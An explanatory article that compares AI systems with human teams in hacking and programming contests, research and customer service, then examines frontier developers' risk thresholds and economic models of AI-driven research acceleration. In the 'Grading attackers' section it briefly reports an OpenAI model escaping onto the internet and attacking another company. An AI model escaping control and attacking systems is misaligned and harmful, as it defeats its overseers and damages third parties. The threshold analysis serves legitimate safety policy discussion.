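Gemini's equivalent team size depends even more on who is on the team. Three students from St. Petersburg beat it, so its equivalent team was at most three people of their ability. No other team of three matched it. ICPC now lists its next finals for April 2027, so the 2025 contest remains the most recent comparison.

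### Hacking contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find hidden pieces of text called flags. In March 2025, Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, helped run one for AI systems and people, with 20 challenges and 403 registered teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that the best AI entry finished in the top 5% and that four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The AI entries were about as fast as the best human teams, whose members had years of practice at this kind of problem.

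Another contest that year, Cyber Apocalypse, illustrates how much the deadline matters. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), written by the developers of an agent called CAI, reports that the agent competed for only three hours and ranked 22nd out of 8,129 teams when it stopped. By the end of the contest it had fallen to 859th, because hundreds of human teams had kept working and overtaken it.

The largest comparison was NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges in November 2025. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers the 958 human teams and 120 teams of AI agents, which worked under human oversight. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69. More than half of the human teams didn't solve anything, so the overall ratio is a poor measure of how AI compares with a skilled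 team.

Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. But the top AI teams were three to four times as fast. Since the challenges are mostly separate, three or four equally good human teams could match that speed by dividing them up, as long as no single challenge took too long. The top AI teams were therefore roughly equivalent to three or four elite human teams on the challenges that the AI could solve. Hacking teams vary in size, so this doesn't translate directly into a number of people.

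Together, the 120 AI teams solved 33 of the challenges, all but three. That total was just one more than the best AI team solved alone, perhaps because many of the teams ran on the same few models.

All of these contests used fixed puzzles. In a 2025 contest where the organisers attacked each team's network while the team defended it, Claude came 10th out of 28, according to Anthropic. The attackers went easier on Claude than on the human teams, so even that rank may overstate its ability.

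Human teams that don't use AI are getting hard to find in newer contests. Help Net Security reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark used AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, compared with three in 2025, though the challenges also changed.

At BSidesSF 2026, an agent system from Veria Labs finished first among 688 teams. It ran several models on each challenge at once and passed useful discoveries between them. But Shapira (2026) points out in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* that 16 teams had the same maximum score. When so many teams solve everything, the score can't show whether an AI is as good as one of those teams or ten of them combined.

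### One person with AI against two without

Unlike contest problems, most teamwork has no right answers. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Participants developed new product ideas for their own parts of the business, either alone or in pairs of one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs could use an AI tool based on GPT-4.

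Experts then rated the proposals. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, people working alone with AI scored 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 higher. On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI also helped people write proposals outside their own speciality, which is much of what a colleague from another department contributes.

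The experiment measured what the AI added to a professional who chose what to ask it and what to keep, since nobody tested the AI on its own. The AI could be said to have replaced the second person, but it only had to match the benefit of adding that person, which was small on this task.

Pairing people up may not even be the best way to use two people. Suppose instead that both work separately and the company picks the better proposal. If scores follow a normal distribution and the company can recognise the better one, its expected score is

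$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56$$

standard deviations above the average. That is more than twice the gain from putting the two people in a pair, and more than the gain from giving one of them AI. The equivalent team would still be two people, but they wouldn't be working as a team.

### Creative ideas from AI teams

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, compared teams of AI agents with human teams. They recruited 114 teams of three or six people, mostly students, and gave each up to 12 minutes per problem to agree on one idea. The problems included reducing plastic waste and coping with an imaginary disease that spreads when people say "sorry". The AI teams also had three or six members and ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and o3.

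Five judges rated every idea for novelty and usefulness without knowing where it came from. The researchers rescaled both ratings to a 0–1 range and multiplied them to get a creativity score. The AI teams averaged 0.297 and the human teams 0.151. The two groups' ideas were about equally useful, so the difference came almost entirely from novelty.

The agents had most of their advantage over the human teams even when working alone. Single agents averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model, already far above the human scores. For the strongest model, a single agent scored 0.306 and the best arrangement of several agents scored 0.345.

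Adding people didn't close the gap either. Human teams of three averaged 0.155 and teams of six averaged 0.142, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If larger teams also did no better, no human team would match even a single agent, and the equivalent team size would be undefined.

But a company that wanted one good idea could ask many small teams and choose the best answer. Five per cent of the human ideas scored above about 0.31, slightly more than the AI teams' average. With 14 separate teams, the chance that at least one would reach that level is

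$$1-0.95^{14}\approx 0.51$$

If somebody could reliably pick out the best idea, 42 people in teams of three would have about an even chance of matching an average idea from an AI team. The same 42 people in one meeting might do no better than a single team of three. The company could also generate more AI ideas and choose the best, which people would find much harder to match. The best AI idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea 0.48, though there were 13 times as many AI ideas to choose from.

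The human teams would probably have done better with more time or with experts in the subject. GPT-4.1 also rewrote every idea in a common style to hide from the judges which ones came from AI, but this may have removed details that made some of the human ideas better. The results apply to quick suggestions from ordinary groups, not to the work of professional design teams over months.

### A crowd against a chess champion

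In April and May 2025, Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, played a single online game against more than 143,000 people. The crowd voted on each of its moves, and each side had a day per move. The pieces started in a shuffled order, which made memorised openings much less useful. After 32 moves, the crowd forced a draw by repeating its checks.

Other grandmasters regularly draw with Carlsen, so the equivalent team for a draw with him could be one sufficiently skilled person. It would therefore be misleading to say that his skill is worth 143,000 people.

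Extra voters also soon stop being useful. Suppose 40% of a large crowd prefers one move, 35% prefers another, and the rest are divided among many others. In a random group of 20 voters, the second move would beat the first about a third of the time. With 10,000 voters, the first move would almost always win. Adding another 100,000 voters of the same kind would not change the result, even if the second move were much better. A few strong players whom the others trusted could change it.

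This limits how well such a crowd can play. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat Carlsen, and it would very probably beat the crowd too. Doubling the crowd wouldn't help, because the larger crowd would mostly vote for the same moves. No fixed number of average players equals one excellent player, and a strong enough opponent may be able to beat any number of them.

### From customer chats to headcount

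Companies usually estimate how many workers an AI equals from the amount of work it completes, without comparing it with a human team. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. This was two thirds of its customer service chats and, Klarna said, as much work as 700 full-time agents would do. Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11.

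Customer service suits this kind of estimate about as well as any work does. Each conversation is separate, so it is reasonable to divide the total hours of work by the hours one person works.

Even so, the equivalent team size depends heavily on what counts as the work. If every conversation took a person 11 minutes, 2.3 million of them would take about 420,000 hours, or more than 2,600 people working 160 hours a month. Klarna's figure of 700 people implies only about 3 minutes of an employee's time per conversation. That could be right if employees handle several chats at once, or if the assistant mostly got the easy questions. The 11 minutes would then be how long customers waited for a solution, rather than how long employees worked on it.

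The estimate also assumes that the assistant's service was as good as a person's. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, and later that year it raised its estimate to 853 full-time employees. An assistant can handle the routine conversations of hundreds of employees while customers still want a person for the rest. But if it handled some of those conversations worse than an employee would have, fewer than 853 people could have matched its service.

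### Estimating engineering hours

Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) is a more careful attempt to measure an AI's output in human terms. Cognition makes Devin, an AI agent that writes software. The company built a second agent to read the record of each Devin session, decide whether the session produced anything useful, and estimate how long an engineer would have taken to do the same work.

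The estimate leaves out Devin's detours and anything the user had already worked out. It assumes the engineer has the right expertise and knows the general structure of the code. A session counts as zero if it proposed code changes and the customer accepted none of them.

To test the method, Cognition asked 126 users how long 258 of their own sessions would have taken without Devin. On the 233 sessions not used to develop the estimator, its estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the users' answers on a logarithmic scale. About half of the estimates were within a factor of two. Estimates were often off by a factor of two or three, but many of these errors cancel out in a large total. The users' total was still 1.4 times the estimator's, and Cognition left this gap uncorrected to keep its figures conservative.

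The users were also guessing, since they had not done the tasks themselves, and those who gave interviews knew they were talking to the company that makes Devin. About half the remaining disagreement came from differences between users rather than between one user's sessions. The method also misses bugs that people find only after accepting a change. A session that saved three hours and then caused a day of repairs would still count as three hours saved.

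Suppose Cognition's method puts a company's Devin sessions for one month at 4,000 hours of human work. At 167 working hours per person per month, that is the work of 24 people, or 34 if the users' higher estimates are right. That many engineers could probably have finished the work in the same month if the sessions were unrelated small jobs, but a single project would probably have needed more of them because of waiting and coordination.

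### Counting lines of proof

Cognition also tried simply counting the lines of code each session added or deleted, which explained only 27% of the variation in users' estimates, about half as much as the full method. Line counts can mislead because a mechanical change can alter thousands of lines in an afternoon, and a two-line repair can take hours of investigation. For the same reason, program length would be a poor measure of how many people it would take to match agents that build a C compiler or a web browser.

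The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

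The table shows how many people it would take to write each version in a year, assuming that one person can write 10,000 lines of Lean a year (an invented figure) and that the work divides perfectly.

| Version | Lines of Lean | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | 17,000,000 | 1,700 |
| 25 November | 76,000 | 8 |

The estimate falls by a factor of about 224, although the theorem is the same. Assuming a different writing speed would change both estimates but not their ratio. The shorter version may have taken more work overall, if someone had to cut it down from the longer one. In that case, measuring by lines would give a smaller equivalent team even though the shorter version took more work.

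A human team would also have no reason to reproduce 17 million lines if 76,000 were enough. Both numbers in the table are for writing out a proof that somebody already has, not for finding one. Mathematicians had been trying to find one since 1859 without success, so it is unclear whether any human team could have matched Alpöge and Claude by the same deadline.

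## Which risk thresholds are stated in people or teams?

AI developers use comparisons with workers and teams to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that could lead to severe harm without extra protection. Some thresholds are about replacing a worker or a team, while others are about how fast AI progresses or how much damage someone could do with a model's help.

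The current texts are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise its framework, but it still applied the 2025 version to its model GPT-6 Astra in September.

The table sorts the main thresholds by what they count. It also includes two definitions from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The last column gives the measure that would come closest to showing that an AI system had crossed each threshold.

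| Threshold | What it counts | Closest measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: an assistant for every researcher | One worker's role | Equivalent team size, per researcher |
| OpenAI: a superhuman research scientist | One worker's role | Neither |
| Anthropic: replacing a rare weapons specialist | One worker's role | Neither |
| Google DeepMind: automating any of its AI research teams | A team | Equivalent team size, for each team |
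| Anthropic: replacing its whole research staff | A team | Equivalent team size, in part |
| AI Futures Project: an automated or superhuman coder | Copies and speed, as well as skill | Both, in part |
| Anthropic: doubling the pace of AI progress | Speed | Growth of the time horizon, in part |
| OpenAI: a new model generation in a fifth of the time | Speed | Growth of the time horizon, in part |
| Google DeepMind: AI progress well above historical rates | An outcome | Growth of the time horizon, in part |
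| OpenAI: attacking well-protected computer systems unaided | An outcome | Neither |
| Google DeepMind: severe expected harm from cyberattacks | An outcome | Neither |

### One worker's role

OpenAI has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research ...", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

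This threshold sets a ratio of engineers to researchers rather than a team size. The same model could correspond to 1,000 engineers at a company with 1,000 researchers and 50 at a company with 50. The assistants don't have to coordinate with one another, because each works for one researcher. The most relevant test would measure how many engineers a typical researcher without AI would need to get as much done by the same deadline. If the answer is at least one, the model has probably reached High.

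A time horizon could help show how long an assignment a researcher can hand to an AI. But a good engineer also asks what the researcher really wants and remembers last month's experiments, and METR's self-contained tasks don't involve either.

*OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure that its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work. The High threshold is about impact, and three days of agent work may include experiments that nobody would have paid an engineer to run. The figure therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI is far past High, although taken literally it would mean three assistants for every researcher. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise by less than such figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

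That caution comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), where the company also says it has built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern is a development goal rather than a risk threshold, but a time horizon would be a good test of it because the definition uses one person's working time.

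One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. For this threshold, who the workers are matters much more than how many there are. The equivalent team might be one person, but only if that person is one of those specialists. A large group of less skilled people might never match the AI. A time horizon measured on software tasks wouldn't show whether an AI had reached the threshold either.

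OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent", one of two ways to reach Critical, creates a similar difficulty. An agent could match a large team by running many routine experiments quickly, without being a better scientist than any person. An agent that is a better scientist might have no equivalent team, if no group of people could find the same ideas by the deadline.

### Replacing a team

Google DeepMind's automation threshold comes closest to being stated as an equivalent team size. An AI system reaches it if it could take over all the work of "any team of researchers" at Google working to make AI more capable, for roughly what the team costs. Google DeepMind recommends stricter security for this threshold than for any other in its framework.

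The threshold gives no number of people and no deadline. "Any team" presumably means every team, so an AI system would have to be able to replace even the hardest one to replace. Suppose a system could match 60 people who write training software but could not replace five people who decide which research ideas to pursue. Its equivalent team size on the first job would be 60, but it would still be below the threshold.

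Anthropic's threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI as examples of fields where this could be dangerous, but for now it evaluates only AI research. A model can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

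Anthropic and Google DeepMind both limit the cost of the AI, while equivalent team size is measured against a fixed deadline. Suppose a research staff costs $500 million a year, and an AI system could do all their work in the same time for $2 billion. At four times the cost of the staff, the system would meet Anthropic's condition but not Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly comparable cost. If the price of computing then fell by three quarters, the system would meet both conditions, but its equivalent team size would stay the same.

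A large equivalent team also doesn't prove that an AI system can replace everybody. A system that did 95% of the work of a 1,000-person staff would do the work of 950 people, but the other 50 might have jobs it could not do, and those jobs could be the most important ones. A long time horizon doesn't prove it either, because METR scores agents on tasks with checkable answers, while a research staff also decides which questions are worth studying.

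Anthropic used to have a threshold for a single junior worker. In March 2025, it separated the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research from the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below the lower, entry-level threshold, but said that reaching this conclusion required more subjective assessments than it would like. The current policy has no threshold for entry-level research. If it was hard to tell whether a model could replace one junior researcher, it will probably be harder to tell whether a model could replace hundreds of researchers with different jobs.

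### Copies and speed

The AI Futures Project's definitions of automated and superhuman coders specify how many copies of the AI can run and how fast they work, as well as how skilled they are. This avoids an ambiguity in the companies' thresholds, since an AI that can replace one engineer has very different consequences depending on whether the company can run one copy or a million.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a definition required 100 copies of an AI, each as skilled as a company's engineers and ten times as fast. On small, unrelated jobs, these copies would do the work of 1,000 engineers. A thousand copies working at an engineer's speed would do as much, but only the fast copies would finish a long chain of dependent steps sooner than an engineer.

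A time horizon on programming tasks could be evidence of skill, and the company would know how many copies its chips can run and how fast each copy works. An equivalent team size would combine skill, speed and the number of copies into one number, but it could hide whether the system's advantage came from speed or from copies. A system that meets either definition of a coder is not necessarily good at choosing which experiments to run, so meeting one would not by itself mean that AI could replace a research team.

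### Doubling the pace of progress

The second way to reach Anthropic's threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power in a year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean making two years of such gains, roughly 81-fold, in one year.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that doubling the pace of progress is different from doubling its researchers' productivity. Twice the research labour may produce much less than twice the progress. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the increase.

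A time horizon is useful here for its growth rate. Its doubling time has fallen from the original 207 days to about 110. If the time horizon were the right measure of overall capability, progress would now be 1.9 times as fast, close to Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. But the pace has risen by only about 17% compared with METR's earlier estimate of 129 days for models released since 2023. Anthropic's rule requires a doubling of the faster baseline, so the second comparison is probably the relevant one, unless AI was already contributing a lot to research in those years. METR's tasks also cover only part of what Anthropic means by overall capability.

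Equivalent team size could help explain why progress has doubled, though it can't show that the doubling happened. If AI agents did only as much research as a few extra employees, they probably did not cause the doubling, but they are a much more plausible cause if they did as much as the whole staff.

The other way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to produce a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold has no number. It requires that using the model substantially accelerate AI progress from historical rates.

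### Grading attackers

The companies' cyber thresholds count neither people nor hours. OpenAI restated its Critical level before releasing Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks for them with no person involved, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is its first model to reach this level.

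Thresholds that describe attacks directly can still be disputed. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported a more cautious view, that the model might have to find more severe flaws to count as Critical, such as ones that give an attacker deep control over an operating system.

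*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND, instead grades attackers by team size, time and budget. AI developers refer to this scale when they decide how well to protect their models. For example, Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security for models that could help with biological and similar weapons. One reason is that the people who would gain most from such a model are probably less capable of stealing it than groups at RAND's level OC3.

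An AI system could reach a level on the same kind of scale by achieving what a human team at that level could with the same time, budget and initial access to the target. Suppose a level stood for 12 skilled attackers with three months and $1 million (these numbers are also invented). At 167 hours a month each, they would work about 6,000 hours. The AI system would also get three months, and its $1 million would have to cover computing and any other purchases.

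To estimate the system's equivalent team size, testers would need realistic networks with active defenders, and results from professional teams of known size attacking the same networks. If the AI succeeded about as often as the 12 people, it would rank at least at their level. Testers would need several targets because one success might be luck. Hacking contests are a poor substitute because their puzzles are short and mostly separate, and the players know that each contains a flaw.

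A time horizon of 27 hours would not rule out such an attack, because much of the 6,000 hours could consist of short searches for flaws, which a swarm of agents can do in parallel. Extra agents help less once an intruder is inside a network, where each piece of access is often needed to get the next. Equivalent team size would be a better guide, as long as testers also fixed the budget. Even then, a single number could be misleading, because an AI might find flaws as well as 50 people but be much worse than one person at talking an employee into giving up a password.

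### Waiting for the outcome

When a threshold is about an outcome, developers should arguably measure the outcome directly. An AI system could match 500 engineers and still speed up progress very little, for example if the company lacked the computing power to run more experiments. A test of one model could also miss a real acceleration. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows rather than from a model alone, so it may use its own record of speeding up research, alongside tests of the models, to judge whether it has reached its thresholds.

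However, outcomes can arrive too late to serve as a warning. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of how long a model generation would take at five times the 2024 pace. If "several months" meant 13 weeks, the company would have gone through about three generations, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before it could confirm from outcomes that it had crossed the threshold. Its policy is then to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards, but it would already have several new generations of models to secure.

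All three companies leave some room to act before a threshold is met. Anthropic's rule applies if the company observes or expects a doubling. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. OpenAI calls a superhuman research scientist a leading indicator but does not define a test for one.

Equivalent team size could make these early warnings more specific. A developer could estimate how many of its researchers would match an AI system on new research projects, given the same deadline and computing power for experiments. It could then strengthen its safeguards when the number reached, say, a tenth of its staff. Anthropic accepts that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for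 relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Using test projects that outsiders could inspect would also address this criticism.

The warning would be useful only if equivalent team size rose noticeably before progress accelerated. This may not happen, because a modest increase in an AI system's speed can multiply its equivalent team size several times when the deadline is close to the critical path. A system could match five researchers at one assessment and 500 at the next. Setting the threshold at a small team would therefore be safer than waiting until AI could replace most of the staff.

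## Does more labour mean faster AI research?

An AI system that does the work of *N* researchers will probably not make AI research *N* times as fast. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers gains a system that does the work of another 9,000. It then has ten times as much research labour, but some of that labour is spent duplicating work or waiting for results, and everybody shares the computing power for experiments. An AI could therefore match a large research staff long before it doubled the pace of AI progress.

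### The parallelisation penalty

Economists often describe research with a model that Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, is the METR researcher who proposed team time. The model can be written as

$$\text{improvement in } A \text{ per year} = \theta\,A^{\phi}\,L^{\lambda}$$

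Here *A* is the efficiency of a company's algorithms, *L* is its research labour, and θ is a constant. With more efficient algorithms, developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

The exponent λ determines how much a company gains from extra researchers. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make ten times as much progress. If λ is below 1, they make less than ten times as much, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) calls a parallelisation penalty. If λ is 0.4, they make 10 to the power of 0.4, or about 2.5, times as much.

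| Researchers | Progress if λ is 1 | If λ is 0.7 | If λ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 times | 100 | 25 | 6.3 |

With an exponent of 0.4, a company would need 5.7 times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast, and 316 times as many to make progress ten times as fast.

The penalty includes effort lost to coordination, as well as losses that are mostly specific to research. If two groups make the same discovery, the second adds almost nothing. A company that has already hired the best people and started on the best ideas will also get less from the next thousand recruits. The open-source projects that Gote and colleagues studied suggest an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.6 for writing code, so 0.4 for research doesn't seem absurdly low, though it hasn't been measured.

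The factor of 2.5 is only the initial gain. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement takes more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at a steady rate. A company that expanded its staff tenfold and then stopped hiring would therefore speed up at first, then slow down again.

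### More researchers or faster ones

The parallelisation penalty applies to people working side by side. If the same researchers did everything ten times as fast, including talking to one another and waiting for one another, they would do ten years' work in one. Leaving experiments aside for now, the result of having *n* researchers who each work *s* times as fast is proportional to

$$s\,n^{\lambda}$$

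With an exponent of 0.4, matching a tenfold increase in researchers' speed would take 316 times as many people working at normal speed. If an AI system made 1,000 researchers ten times as fast, their equivalent team would be 316,000 people. That number is correct under the model, but research would be going only ten times as fast, so treating 316 as the speedup would overstate it by a factor of more than 30.

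*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses three imaginary companies to think about what fast AI researchers could achieve. All three have the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
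| Their ability | The median at a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company after rapid hiring | Among the world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose 200,000 AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people for one calendar year. NormalCorp is an ordinary AI company of the near future, and SlowCorp is the same company with far fewer staff, who are also much slower and less able.

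Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp in its year. Greenblatt, who did most of the writing, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. The step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is no larger than the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. Anyone who expects a large gain from the first step should therefore expect a similar gain from the second, or explain why the two differ. Greenblatt's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would improve its algorithms about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

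The comparison allows for a growing parallelisation penalty. Greenblatt gives AutomatedCorp 50 times as many workers as NormalCorp, but NormalCorp only five times as many as SlowCorp. With an exponent of 0.7 for the lower step and 0.3 for the upper one, each increase multiplies progress by slightly more than three. At the upper step, the fiftyfold increase in working time matters much more than the extra workers. Together they raise effective labour about 160-fold, so a guess of 20 already assumes that most of the extra labour is lost for lack of chips.

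The two steps may differ. People need time to get started, so they may struggle to do anything useful in a week, and Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks if this seems unfair. He also discusses an analogy with growing wheat, in which a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would produce very little, but one with a hundred times as much would produce hardly any more than usual. If AI companies already have about the right balance of people and chips, losing labour could hurt them much more than gaining labour would help.

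Greenblatt doubts that this makes a big difference. The computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, so today's balance between labour and computing power isn't special. He imagines aliens who have our computers but think 50 times as slowly as people. They could also argue that they already have the right balance and that working at human speed wouldn't help them much, but they would presumably be wrong.

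However, researchers adapt to the ratio of chips to staff they have. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher and NormalCorp has 2,500. If a company suddenly had SlowCorp's ratio, its staff would have no good way to use so many chips. A company that had always worked with that ratio would have automated much more of its experimentation, and might not be so far behind NormalCorp. The contrast with SlowCorp therefore probably exaggerates how much labour matters in the long run, though it is hard to say by how much.

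### Do experiments set the pace?

Researchers have to test ideas about training AI models by training models, which takes chips. A very large team of AI researchers could think of thousands of improvements in a day and then wait weeks for the experiments.

A commenter on *Slow corporations* objected that Greenblatt had misunderstood this bottleneck. The commenter argued that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models, and that this number has not grown ten-million-fold since AlexNet because the largest models have grown too. The commenter also asked whether researchers could have invented reasoning models by running many small experiments on models the size of GPT-2, which may be too weak for the technique to show any benefit.

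Greenblatt replied that an automated company could choose to build smaller models, so that it could run many experiments near the size of its largest model. He estimated, with low confidence, that this might mean giving up a factor of about 1,000 in training compute, equivalent to a bit over four years of progress in algorithms. That would be worthwhile if research then went 20 times as fast. The commenter thought the strategy was plausible.

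AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested other ways that abundant labour could save computing power. AI workers could remove subtle bugs before an experiment starts, watch it constantly, and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could also focus on improvements that don't need large experiments, such as better scaffolds for agents. Some of the researchers expected only a small effect. The researchers guessed that overall AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, but emphasised that they were very unsure.

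### Can labour replace computing power?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can substitute for computing power. They combine the two inputs into a total research effort

$$F=\Big(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\Big)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where *K* is computing power for research, *L* is labour, and γ is the weight on computing power. The important quantity is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below 1, a shortage of chips eventually stops extra labour from helping. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for the shortage. The table shows how much research effort increases when labour grows and computing power doesn't, with equal weights and before any parallelisation penalty.

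| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the computing power and research labour that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that period. If companies respond to such a change by using far more computing power per researcher, it must be fairly easy to substitute one for the other. This method gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

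They then repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power. This gave a σ of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

The results differ because the price of a calculation fell, while the price of an experiment near the frontier rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so quickly. Over the same period, wages became a smaller share of research spending. Companies may have switched towards computing power as it became cheaper, or they may have had no substitute for experiments and kept paying for them as they became more expensive.

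The data are also thin, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this implies the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which especially weakens the second estimate. If the first estimate were right, accounting for the size of frontier models should have left σ unchanged, but σ changed.

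Forethought's range of 2 to 20 implies a greater benefit from extra labour than a σ of zero does, perhaps because its interviewees considered how AI could redesign experiments. Past purchases by companies with only human researchers provide little evidence about that. But the interviewees were guessing about a situation that nobody had experienced. A later review, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), still calls the evidence on computing power mixed.

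### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI has made AI research faster comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the assessment for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

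METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gives 1.4.

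METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, so if progress is 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the increase, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

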